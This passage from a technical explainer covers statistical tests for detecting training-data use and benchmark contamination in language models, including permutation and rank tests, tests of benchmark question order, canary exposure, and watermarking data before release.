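The auditor chooses a statistic, for instance the difference between the average scores of the two sets, and computes its real value *T*₀. They then pool all the scores, deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes and compute the statistic again. After *m* such shuffles, *b* of the values *T*₁ to *T*ₘ are at least as large as *T*₀, and the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

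With 999 shuffles, none of them as extreme as the real value, *p* is 1/1,000 = 0.001.

The proof takes a few lines. If the texts are exchangeable, the real division into two sets is just one more random shuffle, so the *m* + 1 values *T*₀ to *T*ₘ are exchangeable too. The p-value is at most *k*/(*m* + 1) only if fewer than *k* of the other values are as large as *T*₀. At most *k* of the *m* + 1 values can meet that condition, and ties only lower the number. Each value is equally likely to be one of them, so

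$$\Pr\!\left[p \le \frac{k}{m+1}\right] \le \frac{k}{m+1}$$

This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. An extreme outlier is in the pool for every shuffle, so it widens the reference distribution as well as affecting the statistic's observed value. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in data over time, points out that any statistic can be used. It could be a clipped mean or the output of a fixed regression, for example. But the auditor must fix the statistic before seeing the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies.

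The 1 in the numerator counts the real arrangement, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that it is necessary. An auditor who used *b*/*m* with 19 shuffles would report a p-value of 0 whenever the real value exceeded all the shuffled ones, which happens 5% of the time by chance alone.

The auditor also has to shuffle units that are exchangeable. In Zhao and colleagues' blog experiment, these are whole posts, because single passages from different posts are not exchangeable.

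### Five tests on eight pairs

Suppose an auditor has eight suspect texts, each matched with a comparison text. The losses are invented, and a positive difference suggests training:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect loss | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Comparison loss | 1.95 | 2.22 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.60 |
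| Difference | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +1.50 |

The average difference is 0.22, but pair 8 raises the standard deviation even more than it raises the average, and the t-test gives a p-value of 0.134.

With pairs, a shuffle swaps the two texts in a pair, which reverses the sign of the difference. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, few enough to list. Only two patterns give an average as high as the real one, so the permutation test of the mean has a p-value of 2/256.

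The *sign test* uses only the signs of the differences, not their sizes, and seven of the eight differences are positive. Eight flips of a fair coin give at least seven heads with probability 9/256.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by absolute size, from 1 to 8, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the only negative difference is the smallest, so the sum is 1. Two of the 256 sign patterns give a sum of 1 or less.

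The *Mann–Whitney test* ignores the pairing and compares every suspect text with every comparison text. The comparison text has the higher loss in 37 of the 64 combinations, so the AUC is 37/64, or 0.578. The test checks whether this AUC is higher than chance would produce. It does badly here because difficulty varies far more between pairs than within them.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value | p-value with pair 8 swapped |
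|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Mean difference is zero, and differences are normal or numerous | 0.134 | 0.777 |
| Permutation test of the mean | Differences are symmetric around zero | 0.008 | 0.508 |
| Sign test | Each difference is as likely to be positive as negative | 0.035 | 0.145 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Differences are symmetric around zero | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Mann–Whitney | Both groups have the same distribution | 0.323 | 0.520 |

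All five also assume that the pairs are independent of each other, and Mann–Whitney assumes that the texts within a pair are too.

In the last column, the outlier has the opposite sign. The permutation test of the mean is still valid but useless, because the sign of pair 8 alone decides whether the average is positive. The signed-rank test gives pair 8 only the highest of eight ranks, however large its value. That is still too much weight in so small a sample, but with twelve pairs of the same kind the test's p-value would be 0.021, even though the average would still be negative.

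### What skew and unequal spread do to rank tests

Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, but the signed-rank test assumes that the paired differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, state this null hypothesis explicitly when they apply the test to the log-probabilities that a model gives the same words by two routes. If a coin flip decided which text in each pair was made public, the assumption holds because swapping the texts reverses the sign of the difference. Otherwise, skew can make the test reject too often even when the mean difference is zero. For example, if the differences follow an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero, only 37% of them are positive. With 100 pairs, a signed-rank test for low values at a nominal 5% level then rejects about half the time.

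*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) proposes that an owner publish one machine-written rephrasing of each document and keep several others private, each generated with a different random key. The test subtracts the private versions' average perplexity from the public version's perplexity. If the model never saw any of them, the expected difference is zero. But an average of several values is less skewed than a single value, so the difference is skewed in the same direction as the public version's perplexity. With right-skewed perplexities, a signed-rank test, which assumes symmetric differences, would produce too many false positives. Ranking the public version among all the versions of the same document avoids this problem, because every rank is equally likely if the model saw none of them.

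Rastogi and colleagues use a paired t-test instead, after clipping the top 5% of outliers. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) measured the t-test's false positive rate by drawing 1,000 random sets of keys for models that had never seen the texts. Without clipping, the rate on MMLU was 15.8% at a nominal 5%. The paper attributes this to a small average difference that any fixed set of keys leaves even without training. If all documents share the same keys, a key that happens to suit the model lowers the perplexity of every public version, and adding documents doesn't average this out. Because the owner drew the keys at random, an exact test has to shuffle the keys.

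The Mann–Whitney test is exact if the two groups have the same distribution, but not if they merely have the same mean. Suppose 100 suspect texts and 1,000 comparison texts have normally distributed scores with equal means, and the suspect scores vary three times as much, perhaps because they cover more topics. The model has trained on neither group. The approximate false positive rates are:

| Test | Nominal 5% | Nominal 0.1% |
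|---|---|---|
| Permutation test of the difference in means | 23% | 8% |
| Mann–Whitney | 12% | 1.4% |

Rejecting the null hypothesis is formally correct here, because the distributions do differ, but the accusation that the model was trained on the data is still false. Shuffling mixes the two groups, so the small group no longer has the larger spread, and the difference in means varies too little across shuffles.

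The *studentised permutation test* repairs this by using a different statistic. For the real data and for every shuffle, the auditor computes

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_C}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

where *S* stands for the suspect set and *C* for the comparison set. Dividing by the standard error puts real and shuffled values on the same scale whatever the spreads. The test is still exact when the texts are exchangeable, since any statistic is allowed, and in large samples it is also approximately valid when only the means are equal. That second guarantee needs a finite variance, so very heavy tails weaken it again. Groups of equal size help too. In the example, they would bring the plain permutation test back to about 5% and Mann–Whitney to about 6%.

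None of this corrects for distribution shift. With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC of 0.55 gives a Mann–Whitney p-value of about 0.00005, whether the cause is training or a difference in publication dates.

### When only a few texts carry the signal

Rank tests work best when training shifts most scores a little. Suppose a model memorised 3 of 1,000 suspect articles and learned nothing measurable from the others. Against 1,000 comparison texts, those three articles raise the AUC from 0.5 to only 0.5015. A Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level would detect this about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false positive rate.

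A larger comparison set helps more than a different statistic. The three highest scores all belong to suspect texts, but a random shuffle puts all three in the suspect set one time in eight, so counting how many of the top three are suspect gives a p-value of 0.125. An average of the raw scores does no better if its excess comes from the same three texts. With 9,000 comparison texts, the chance of all three landing in the suspect set falls to 0.001, but unequal groups make the test more sensitive to differences in spread.

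### The order of a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no comparison texts. The order of the questions in a benchmark file usually means nothing, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model that was trained on it may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign the published order a higher probability. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, computes its log-probability, repeats this for shuffled orders, and calculates the permutation p-value as before.

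This basic version has two drawbacks. The number of shuffles sets a floor on the p-value. A model may also prefer certain orders for reasons of its own, such as those that put duplicate questions side by side, and the published order then has to beat nearly all of these. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into *r* blocks of consecutive questions, which they call shards, and shuffle only within each shard. For shard *i* they compute

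$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and run a one-sided t-test of whether the average of the *r* values is above zero. The published order now only has to do better than average, and to do so consistently across shards.

The test's power was measured on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia, with ten test sets added. The test sets were shuffled beforehand so that the null hypothesis was certain to hold for a model that had not seen them.

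| Test set | Questions | Copies in training data | Basic permutation test | Sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | about 10⁻³⁸ or less |

The four sets with 50 or 100 copies gave the same results as Natural Questions. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets with two copies but was reliable only with about four or more. It worked best with 10 to 20 shards, and more than 25 shuffles per shard added little.

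The tiny p-values in the last column come from a t-distribution fitted to 50 shards. The proof of validity assumes independent questions and a finite variance, and holds only in the limit of large samples, so 10⁻³⁸ is best read as "very small". An auditor can get exact p-values from the same computations. Under the null hypothesis, the published order of each shard is equally likely to be any of the orders already scored for that shard. The auditor can therefore score one shuffle of the whole benchmark by picking one of these orders at random for each shard and adding up their log-probabilities, and can repeat this a million times without running the model again.

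The test found little when Oren and colleagues applied it to the public models LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Apart from MMLU, which needed separate treatment, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They describe this result as borderline given the number of tests.

### What defeats the order test

The test can succeed only if the model saw many of the questions in their published order. Rastogi and colleagues note that large parts of the dataset must therefore have shared a context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. A developer who shuffles individual questions into the training data destroys the signal, whether or not they meant to hide anything. The test also fails if the questions circulate in several orders, if the model saw only paraphrases, or if it trained on the textbook the questions came from.

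The test can also give false positives, because not every benchmark is in random order. MMLU has 57 files, one per subject. For 14 of them, the test gave a positive result with GPT-2, a model family older than MMLU, or with BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues dropped these files and combined the p-values of the other 43, which gave 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They acknowledge that these combined values no longer prove anything.

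An auditor can check a file's order without a language model, for example by testing whether neighbouring questions have similar lengths. *DOMIC* shows that a permutation test with such a statistic is an exact test of exchangeability. A low p-value rules out the order test for that file, but a high one gives no assurance that the order test is valid, since no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single dataset. Tied values need care, because ranking them by their position in the file builds the order into the ranks. Benchmark makers can solve the problem by shuffling their questions before release, and Oren and colleagues urge them to do so and to say publicly that they did.

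### How the order test has fared since

Later audits have mostly found little evidence of contamination. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the sharded test to 14 models and four benchmarks. Only one of the 56 p-values was below 0.05, fewer than the 2.8 expected by chance. That result, 0.044 for OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, was counted as contamination, although 56 independent tests of uncontaminated models would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 94% of the time.

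In the same audit, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to fill in hidden wrong answers from ARC-Challenge. It reproduced their wording closely enough to score 0.67, above the threshold of 0.4, but the order test gave a p-value of 0.178 for the same model and benchmark. Qwen's developers may have trained on the questions in a different order, which the order test does not detect.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) ran an exchangeability test on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and found no evidence that memorised items drive refusals in eight small models. Its checks cover only verbatim exposure.

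Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tested models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-OneVision appeared to test positive on the pathology benchmark PathVQA (p = 0.0020), but so did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), a general-purpose model from 2023 with no known training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the order of the benchmark file, which groups questions by source slide.

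They consider two other findings sound: Qwen2.5-VL on the benchmark SLAKE (*p* = 0.0005), and five models on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, for which BLIP-2 had a p-value of 1.000. There are reasons to doubt these too. Xu and colleagues write that they can repeat the test from saved scores for individual questions, without running the model. The sum of these scores is the same in every order, so their statistic must depend on where the high and low scores are in the file. It then measures whether easy questions cluster together, not whether the model has learned the order of the questions. If a file is in random order, a p-value of 1.000 is about as unlikely as one of 0.0005, so BLIP-2's result suggests that the file itself is not randomly ordered.

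A related method shuffles the answer options within a question. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) compares the original order of four options with the other 23 possible orders, and treats the question as leaked if the model assigns the original order the highest probability. If the options were in random order, this would wrongly flag 1 in 24 unseen questions. But writers often sort numbers by size and put "all of the above" last, which can raise the error rate.

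Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, trained models for ten passes on 300 questions and tested whether the method could tell those questions from 300 others. The F1 scores, which combine the share of leaked questions found with the share of flagged questions that were actually leaked, ranged from 78% to 96%. An F1 of 78% could mean that the method found two thirds of the leaked questions and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, or that it found all the leaked questions and wrongly flagged 57% of the others. An auditor therefore can't judge from the F1 score alone how far to trust the method when it flags a question.

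### The order of a known training run

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so its order is random by construction. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this order to test whether one model descends from another. Models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the product should therefore assign somewhat higher probabilities to texts from late in the original model's training.

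The tester needs the original run's texts and the step *tᵢ* at which each one occurred. They compute the suspect model's log-likelihood for a random sample of *n* of these texts and then Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the ranks of the likelihoods and the ranks of the steps. If the suspect model is independent of the run, every assignment of steps to texts is equally likely, and a permutation test is exact. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues save time by using the known distribution of

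$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

which is close to a t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so sample size matters a great deal. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 texts and about 10⁻²³ with a million. Subtracting the log-likelihood of an independent reference model cut the number of texts needed by a factor of about ten.

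Across more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. For the twelve OLMo descendants, it was always below 10⁻⁴. The three Pythia descendants with p-values above 10⁻⁵ had deteriorated badly during fine-tuning, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original. The data order from OLMo 7B's first pass was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of pretraining (*p* < 10⁻¹⁰), and in a later version after 2.3 trillion (*p* < 10⁻⁴). These tests required querying 64 million and 256 million tokens, respectively.

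This test detects whether a model derives from a particular training run, not whether a developer used a particular text. Two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on heavily overlapping data in independent orders, one on the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The first model's likelihoods had almost no correlation with the second's training order. The test would therefore miss a developer who copied an entire dataset and reshuffled it. It could also give a positive result for a model trained from scratch on the same data in the same order.

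A rights holder can still use the test indirectly. If a closed product turns out to descend from an open model, the open model's published training data show what the product's ancestor was trained on. The test can also reveal errors in a model's documentation. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model is documented as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its likelihoods follow the order of the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

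## Random marks placed in data before release

The owner of a text can supply the missing null distribution by adding a random mark to the text before publishing it. The owner prepares several versions that differ only in this mark, publishes one chosen at random, and keeps the rest secret.

### The rank bound

Suppose there are *N* candidate versions. A candidate's rank is the number of candidates, itself included, whose loss is no higher than its own. The lowest loss has rank 1, and ties count against the owner. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the owner drew the published version *x* uniformly, and independently of the model, then under the null hypothesis

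$$\Pr[\text{rank}(x) \le k] \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The proof starts with a fixed model. Its losses on the *N* candidates are fixed numbers, and at most *k* candidates can have a rank of *k* or lower. Because the draw is independent of the model, it picks each candidate with probability 1/*N*, so it picks one of these candidates with probability at most *k*/*N*. This bound holds for every model, so it also holds on average over all the models the developer might have trained.

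The bound holds even if the candidates include a text that gets an unusually low loss from half of all innocent models, as in the earlier example. The owner has only a 1/*N* chance of drawing that text.

A published version that ranks first of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.001, and one that ranks tenth gives 0.01. Sometimes there are too many candidates to score, as when a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. The auditor can then score 999 other numbers drawn at random and use the permutation formula, which again gives 0.001 if the published number ranks first.

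An owner who tests several documents together needs fewer versions of each. Suppose the owner writes two versions of each of ten documents and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which to publish. If the model has a lower loss on the published version in all ten pairs, the p-value is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. More documents are needed if the published version has the lower loss less consistently. With 1,000 pairs, a lower loss on 550 of the published versions gives a p-value of about 0.0009 in a sign test.

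### How the two conditions can fail

The first condition is that the owner chooses which version to publish at random. An owner who publishes the best-written version breaks this condition, and so does one who draws a version, dislikes it and draws again. Any quality check has to come before the draw. Comparing a human original with machine rewrites also fails, because language models tend to give machine-written text a lower loss whether or not they trained on it. Rastogi and colleagues found that a word-count classifier could tell originals from rewrites with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five datasets, but did no better than chance at telling apart rewrites made with different random keys.

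An owner could also cheat by testing all the candidates on the finished model and then claiming to have published the one that ranked first. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) prevent this with a trusted third party that hands out the candidates and records a cryptographic commitment to the chosen one. A commitment is a short code that hides the choice but makes it impossible to change later.

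Second, the mark must not influence other text that the developer may collect. The title "Harry Potter" did not meet this condition because thousands of web pages repeat the name. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in a part of a page's code that browsers do not display, where crawlers will collect it but hardly anyone will read it.

Rewritten documents are more prone to this problem. Rastogi and colleagues argue that reviews and summaries of the public version should make the private ones equally predictable, because all versions have the same meaning, but this reasoning does not apply to quotations. A blog that quotes a marked sentence also spreads its wording, so a model trained only on the blog may give the public version a lower loss. The test would correctly detect that marked text reached the model, but the owner would be wrong to conclude that the whole document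 did.

The private versions also need to stay secret, although a leak harms the data's owner rather than the developer. An auditor who scores them through a company's interface sends them to that company. If a later model is trained on them, the public version will no longer stand out when that model is tested.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called such marks *canaries*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. They inserted canaries into training data to find out how much a model memorises, and defined a canary's *exposure* as

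$$\text{exposure}(x) = \log_2 N - \log_2 \text{rank}(x)$$

The rank bound gives a p-value of rank(*x*)/*N*, and exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that p-value, so *p* = 2^(−exposure). Ten bits of exposure correspond to a p-value of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it.

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. The network ranked the inserted number as the most likely of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30 bits. The second most likely number differed from it by one digit.

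Their largest test was on Smart Compose, a Google product that completes sentences in emails. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only about 10. This reassured Google, because the model was still very unlikely to write the canary in someone's email. But the same exposure corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, so an outside auditor could use a rank test to detect training on a text that the model would practically never reproduce.

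Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, derives the distribution of exposure for a model that has memorised nothing. A canary's rank is then uniform, so the probability of an exposure of at least *e* bits is about 2^(−*e*). The median is 1 bit, a quarter of canaries exceed 2 bits, and the mean is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, so an average exposure of 1.4 is not evidence of memorisation. Jagielski prefers the median because outliers are common in canary experiments and distort the mean.

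These baselines apply to exposures calculated from actual ranks. Carlini and colleagues also fit a curve to estimate exposures beyond the sampled ranks, but the rank bound does not apply to those estimates.

Exposure also depends on when the model sees the canary. In a small model trained repeatedly on the same data, exposure jumped after each batch that contained the canary and then mostly declined. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a few copies seen very late in training can leave a stronger trace than many more copies seen earlier. An owner can't control this timing, so the same mark may be easy to detect in one model and undetectable in another.

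### Identifier strings in benchmarks

The best-known canary is a unique hexadecimal string in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. It was designed to help developers find and remove those files, not for a statistical test. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string, and so could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

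A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for a model to produce the right one by chance, so a model that writes it must have had it in its training data or prompt. This proves that the model was exposed to the identifier, but not to the questions. According to the same post, other benchmarks copied the BIG-bench string into their own files, and it also appeared in blog posts about evaluation. A model could have learned it from any of these without training on any BIG-bench questions.

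A model that can't reproduce the canary string may still have been trained on the benchmark. Its developer may have used a copy of the questions without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. A model may also reproduce the string even though its developer tried to keep benchmarks out of the training data. Google has confirmed that it does not filter by canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data.

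A benchmark maker who wants to test whether a model was trained on the questions has to randomize the questions themselves, for example by secretly choosing one of two wordings for each at random.

### Invisible characters

Li and colleagues hide random marks in ordinary text using Unicode characters that take up no space on the page. They picked 121 such characters and grouped them into "syllables" of four, because single characters were hard to detect. Each mark has eight syllables. The first five form a cue and the last three form a reply. The owner inserts the syllables repeatedly between the words of a document, with most of the cue in one passage and the reply in the next.

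The auditor needs only the model's output. They prompt the model with a passage that contains the cue and check whether the reply appears in the continuation, then do the same with the unused marks. The score is the number of successes instead of the loss, and the published mark must score highest.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, of which 40 or 60 carried the mark. The test detected 29 of 30 marks. The replies tied to 99 unused marks never appeared in more than 100,000 attempts. The guaranteed bound on the p-value is only 1/100, because each published mark was compared with 99 others, but the absence of those replies suggests that an owner with more candidate marks could get a much lower p-value.

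The missed mark shows that the method's power was overestimated. For Mistral and news articles, a prompt succeeded about 30% of the time on average. From this, Li and colleagues calculated a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ that all the prompts for a mark would fail. Yet one of the five marks in this setting produced no replies. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but a model apparently tends to memorise a given mark either well or hardly at all. The false positive bound is unaffected because it depends only on the random draw.

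With Mistral and news articles, the success rate per prompt rose sharply with the number of marked documents, from 4% with 30 to 30% with 40 and 77% with 50. All of these results are for fine-tuning with adapters (small sets of added parameters), and Li and colleagues make no claim about pretraining.

### Secret choices among paraphrases

Rewriting a text can mark it without adding odd characters. In STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues' method, one rewrite is published and the others are kept private. Llama 3 70B writes each version with a watermark. At every step, the program uses that version's secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green words slightly more likely.

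To test the method, the researchers continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks, with each question appearing once. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU to 0.0000066 for GSM8K. Rewrites without the watermark gave p-values between 0.0014 and 0.02. Using more private versions improved detection, up to about five.

STAMP's designers found no false positives in 12 checks of its t-test, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.73. However, *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, which measured the 15.8% error rate at a nominal 5%, also found that clipping outliers, as STAMP prescribes, makes false positives more common. Clipping shifted the average difference in the direction that indicates training, and the false positive rate then exceeded the nominal rate for every model and dataset tested.

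If an owner uses the same public key and four private keys for all documents, there has been only one random draw from five candidates, so by the rank bound an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/5. Drawing separately for each document makes the draws independent, and a test on 1,000 documents can then give a very small, valid p-value.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* describes a different method with an exact test. The owner secretly draws 250 pairs from the dataset's moderately common words. GPT-5 then edits the questions so that the words in each pair occur together more often. For example, a question that originally asked which activity would protect wildlife habitats was edited to ask which action "by people on the planet" would protect them.

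The auditor asks the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and measures how strongly every possible pair of words is associated in them. A pair counts as elevated if its correlation exceeds the one in the original data by a set amount. If *N* pairs were possible, *K* of them are elevated, and *X* of the *d* secret pairs are among those, the p-value is

$$p = \Pr[Z \ge X], \qquad Z \sim \text{Hypergeometric}(N, K, d)$$

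The p-value is the probability of getting at least *X* elevated pairs when drawing *d* pairs at random. For example, if 2% of all pairs are elevated, the auditor expects 5 among the 250 secret pairs, and finding 12 gives a p-value of about 0.005. The p-value is valid however the words are related to each other, because only the owner's draw is treated as random.

After three fine-tuning passes over 1,000 marked questions, the test detected the marks in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. The runs covered three benchmarks and four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Mixing the marked questions with other text weakened the signal. When marked questions made up 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was still below 0.05 for the two larger models but about 0.18 and 0.19 for the two smaller ones. The test has not been tried on pretraining, where marked questions would make up a far smaller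 share of the tokens.

In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) choose the paraphrase deliberately. Llama 3.1 405B writes ten versions of each document, and a second model computes their Min-K%++ scores. The owner publishes a version whose score is close to the original's. The test then checks whether the ratio between the published version's score and the original's differs between the suspect model and the second model.

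A 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on the marked texts and 5 billion other tokens gave p-values between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶⁰. Before this training, the same model gave p-values of 0.003, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.59. Three of those four would be false positives at the 5% level, which is why the method needs its threshold of 0.0001. No theorem supports that threshold, because the test assumes that two different models respond to paraphrasing in the same way.

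Shetty and colleagues also tried choosing the paraphrase at random and got a false positive (*p* = 0.00002) on Wikipedia texts. The rank bound requires a random choice, but their test did not use that randomness. The result would have been exact if they had used the suspect model to rank the published paraphrase against the nine unused ones.

| Mark | Models and training | Detected | False positives |
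|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked rewrites (Rastogi and colleagues) | Pythia 1B, each question seen once among 6.7 billion tokens | 4 of 4 benchmarks | 0 of 12 in their own checks; up to 15.8% at a nominal 5% in a later one |
| Secret word pairs (*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*) | Four models, three fine-tuning passes | 58 of 60 runs at 5% | Generally below the stated rate over 1,000 random keys |
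| Selected paraphrases (Shetty and colleagues) | Pythia 410M, mixed with 5 billion tokens | 4 of 4 datasets at 0.01% | 0 of 4 at 0.01%; 3 of 4 at 5% |
| Invisible characters (Li and colleagues) | Two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning with 40 or 60 marked documents | 29 of 30 marks | None seen; guaranteed at most 1% |

The detection rates are not comparable because the models, the amount of training and the thresholds differ. When Shetty and colleagues ran STAMP on their smaller model, it detected two of four datasets at the 5% level and wrongly flagged one of the four before training.

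### How marks get lost

Developers routinely clean their data, which will remove some marks. Deduplication removes repeated passages, so a string that an owner puts on a thousand pages may reach the model only once. Giving each page its own string avoids this, but the model then has only one chance to learn each string. Filters for unusual text can also remove marks. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) points out that developers who can tell canaries from real sequences can remove them before training.

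Li and colleagues' invisible characters survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including those for the Pile and FineWeb, a large web collection, but a developer who knows about them can delete them with one line of code. Secret word pairs can't be removed so easily. With Llama 3 8B, they remained detectable at the 5% level after random deletions, synonym substitutions or added emojis at rates of 20% or 30%.

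Marks are less likely to survive thorough rewriting by another language model. Rewriting can remove both hidden characters and chosen wordings while keeping the content, so a developer could train on every fact in a marked document without leaving evidence. Removing the marks does not cause false accusations, because the rank bound holds whatever the developer does to the data. It does lower the test's power, so a negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the text.

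Someone could also copy a published mark into unrelated data to frame a developer or confuse an audit. The commitment does not prevent this, and Li and colleagues leave the problem open.

### What marks do to a benchmark

A mark that changes the difficulty of the questions defeats the purpose of a benchmark. Replacing letters with look-alike Unicode characters does the most damage, because it changes how the model divides words into tokens. In tests by Rastogi and colleagues, this substitution lowered Mistral 7B's score on the TriviaQA benchmark from 67.2% to 46.0%. It also put Mistral ahead of Llama 3 8B, which had scored higher on the original questions. With STAMP's rewrites, Mistral scored 65.9%, and the order of the five tested models stayed the same on all four benchmarks.

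Small changes in the average can hide damaged questions. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* used a language model to check whether each marked MMLU question still had the same correct answer. The check found the answer unchanged for 96.0% of the questions edited with word pairs, but for only 82.0% of those rewritten with the type of watermark that STAMP uses. Part of the gap may come from the editing models, since GPT-5 made the word-pair edits and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting. A benchmark maker should have someone check all the candidate wordings before choosing one at random.

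For other texts, the author needs to check the rewrite. Researchers reviewed STAMP's rewrites of 40 of their abstracts. They preferred the new version in 4 cases, accepted it in 24, and found that 11 needed minor edits and one needed major edits. A novelist or poet might accept none, and for such texts invisible characters have the advantage of leaving every word unchanged.

### When the developer tosses the coin

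A cooperating developer can randomize which texts it trains on. It tosses a coin for each of, say, 100 texts, trains only on those that come up heads, and seals the list. An auditor who sees only the model then guesses which texts were in the training data. If inclusion left no trace, the number of correct guesses follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, and the probability of 64 or more is about 0.003. Banaei and colleagues used this design in their OLMo 2 experiment, tossing a coin for each matched pair of documents.

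This design can check a developer's claim that a model has unlearned certain texts. If the auditor can still pick out the texts that were included in training, the model has kept some trace of them. A failed test is weak evidence of unlearning unless the same test succeeded beforehand. Testing both before and after also guards against a developer who never trained on the texts.

Developers can use the included and excluded texts to check a privacy guarantee as well. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one training record can affect a model, and its parameter ε caps the power of every membership test at *e*^ε times its false positive rate. Jagielski shows that a median canary exposure of *E* bits implies

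$$\varepsilon \ge \ln(2)\,(E-1)$$

If the median exposure is 4 bits, half the canaries have a lower loss than at least 15/16 of the excluded strings. A test with that threshold has a power of 1/2 and a false positive rate of 1/16. The power is eight times the false positive rate, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1. If each canary appeared ten times in the training data, the bound for a single record is a tenth of that. The developer must also account for sampling error, because it estimates both rates from a limited number of canaries.

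Good results on canaries do not guarantee that other records are safe, because a developer that chooses strings its model hardly memorises will find little memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* notes that developers include canary tests in their reports, but that it is uncertain what the results imply for the rest of the data.

None of these methods helps an owner whose text is already public without a mark. The owner can publish a marked edition, but the mark will cover only copies that developers collect after that, and a model may have learned the text from an older copy. A developer could randomly choose which old texts to include in its next training run, but that would not show whether it used them to train its existing models.

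## Estimating very small p-values from the tail

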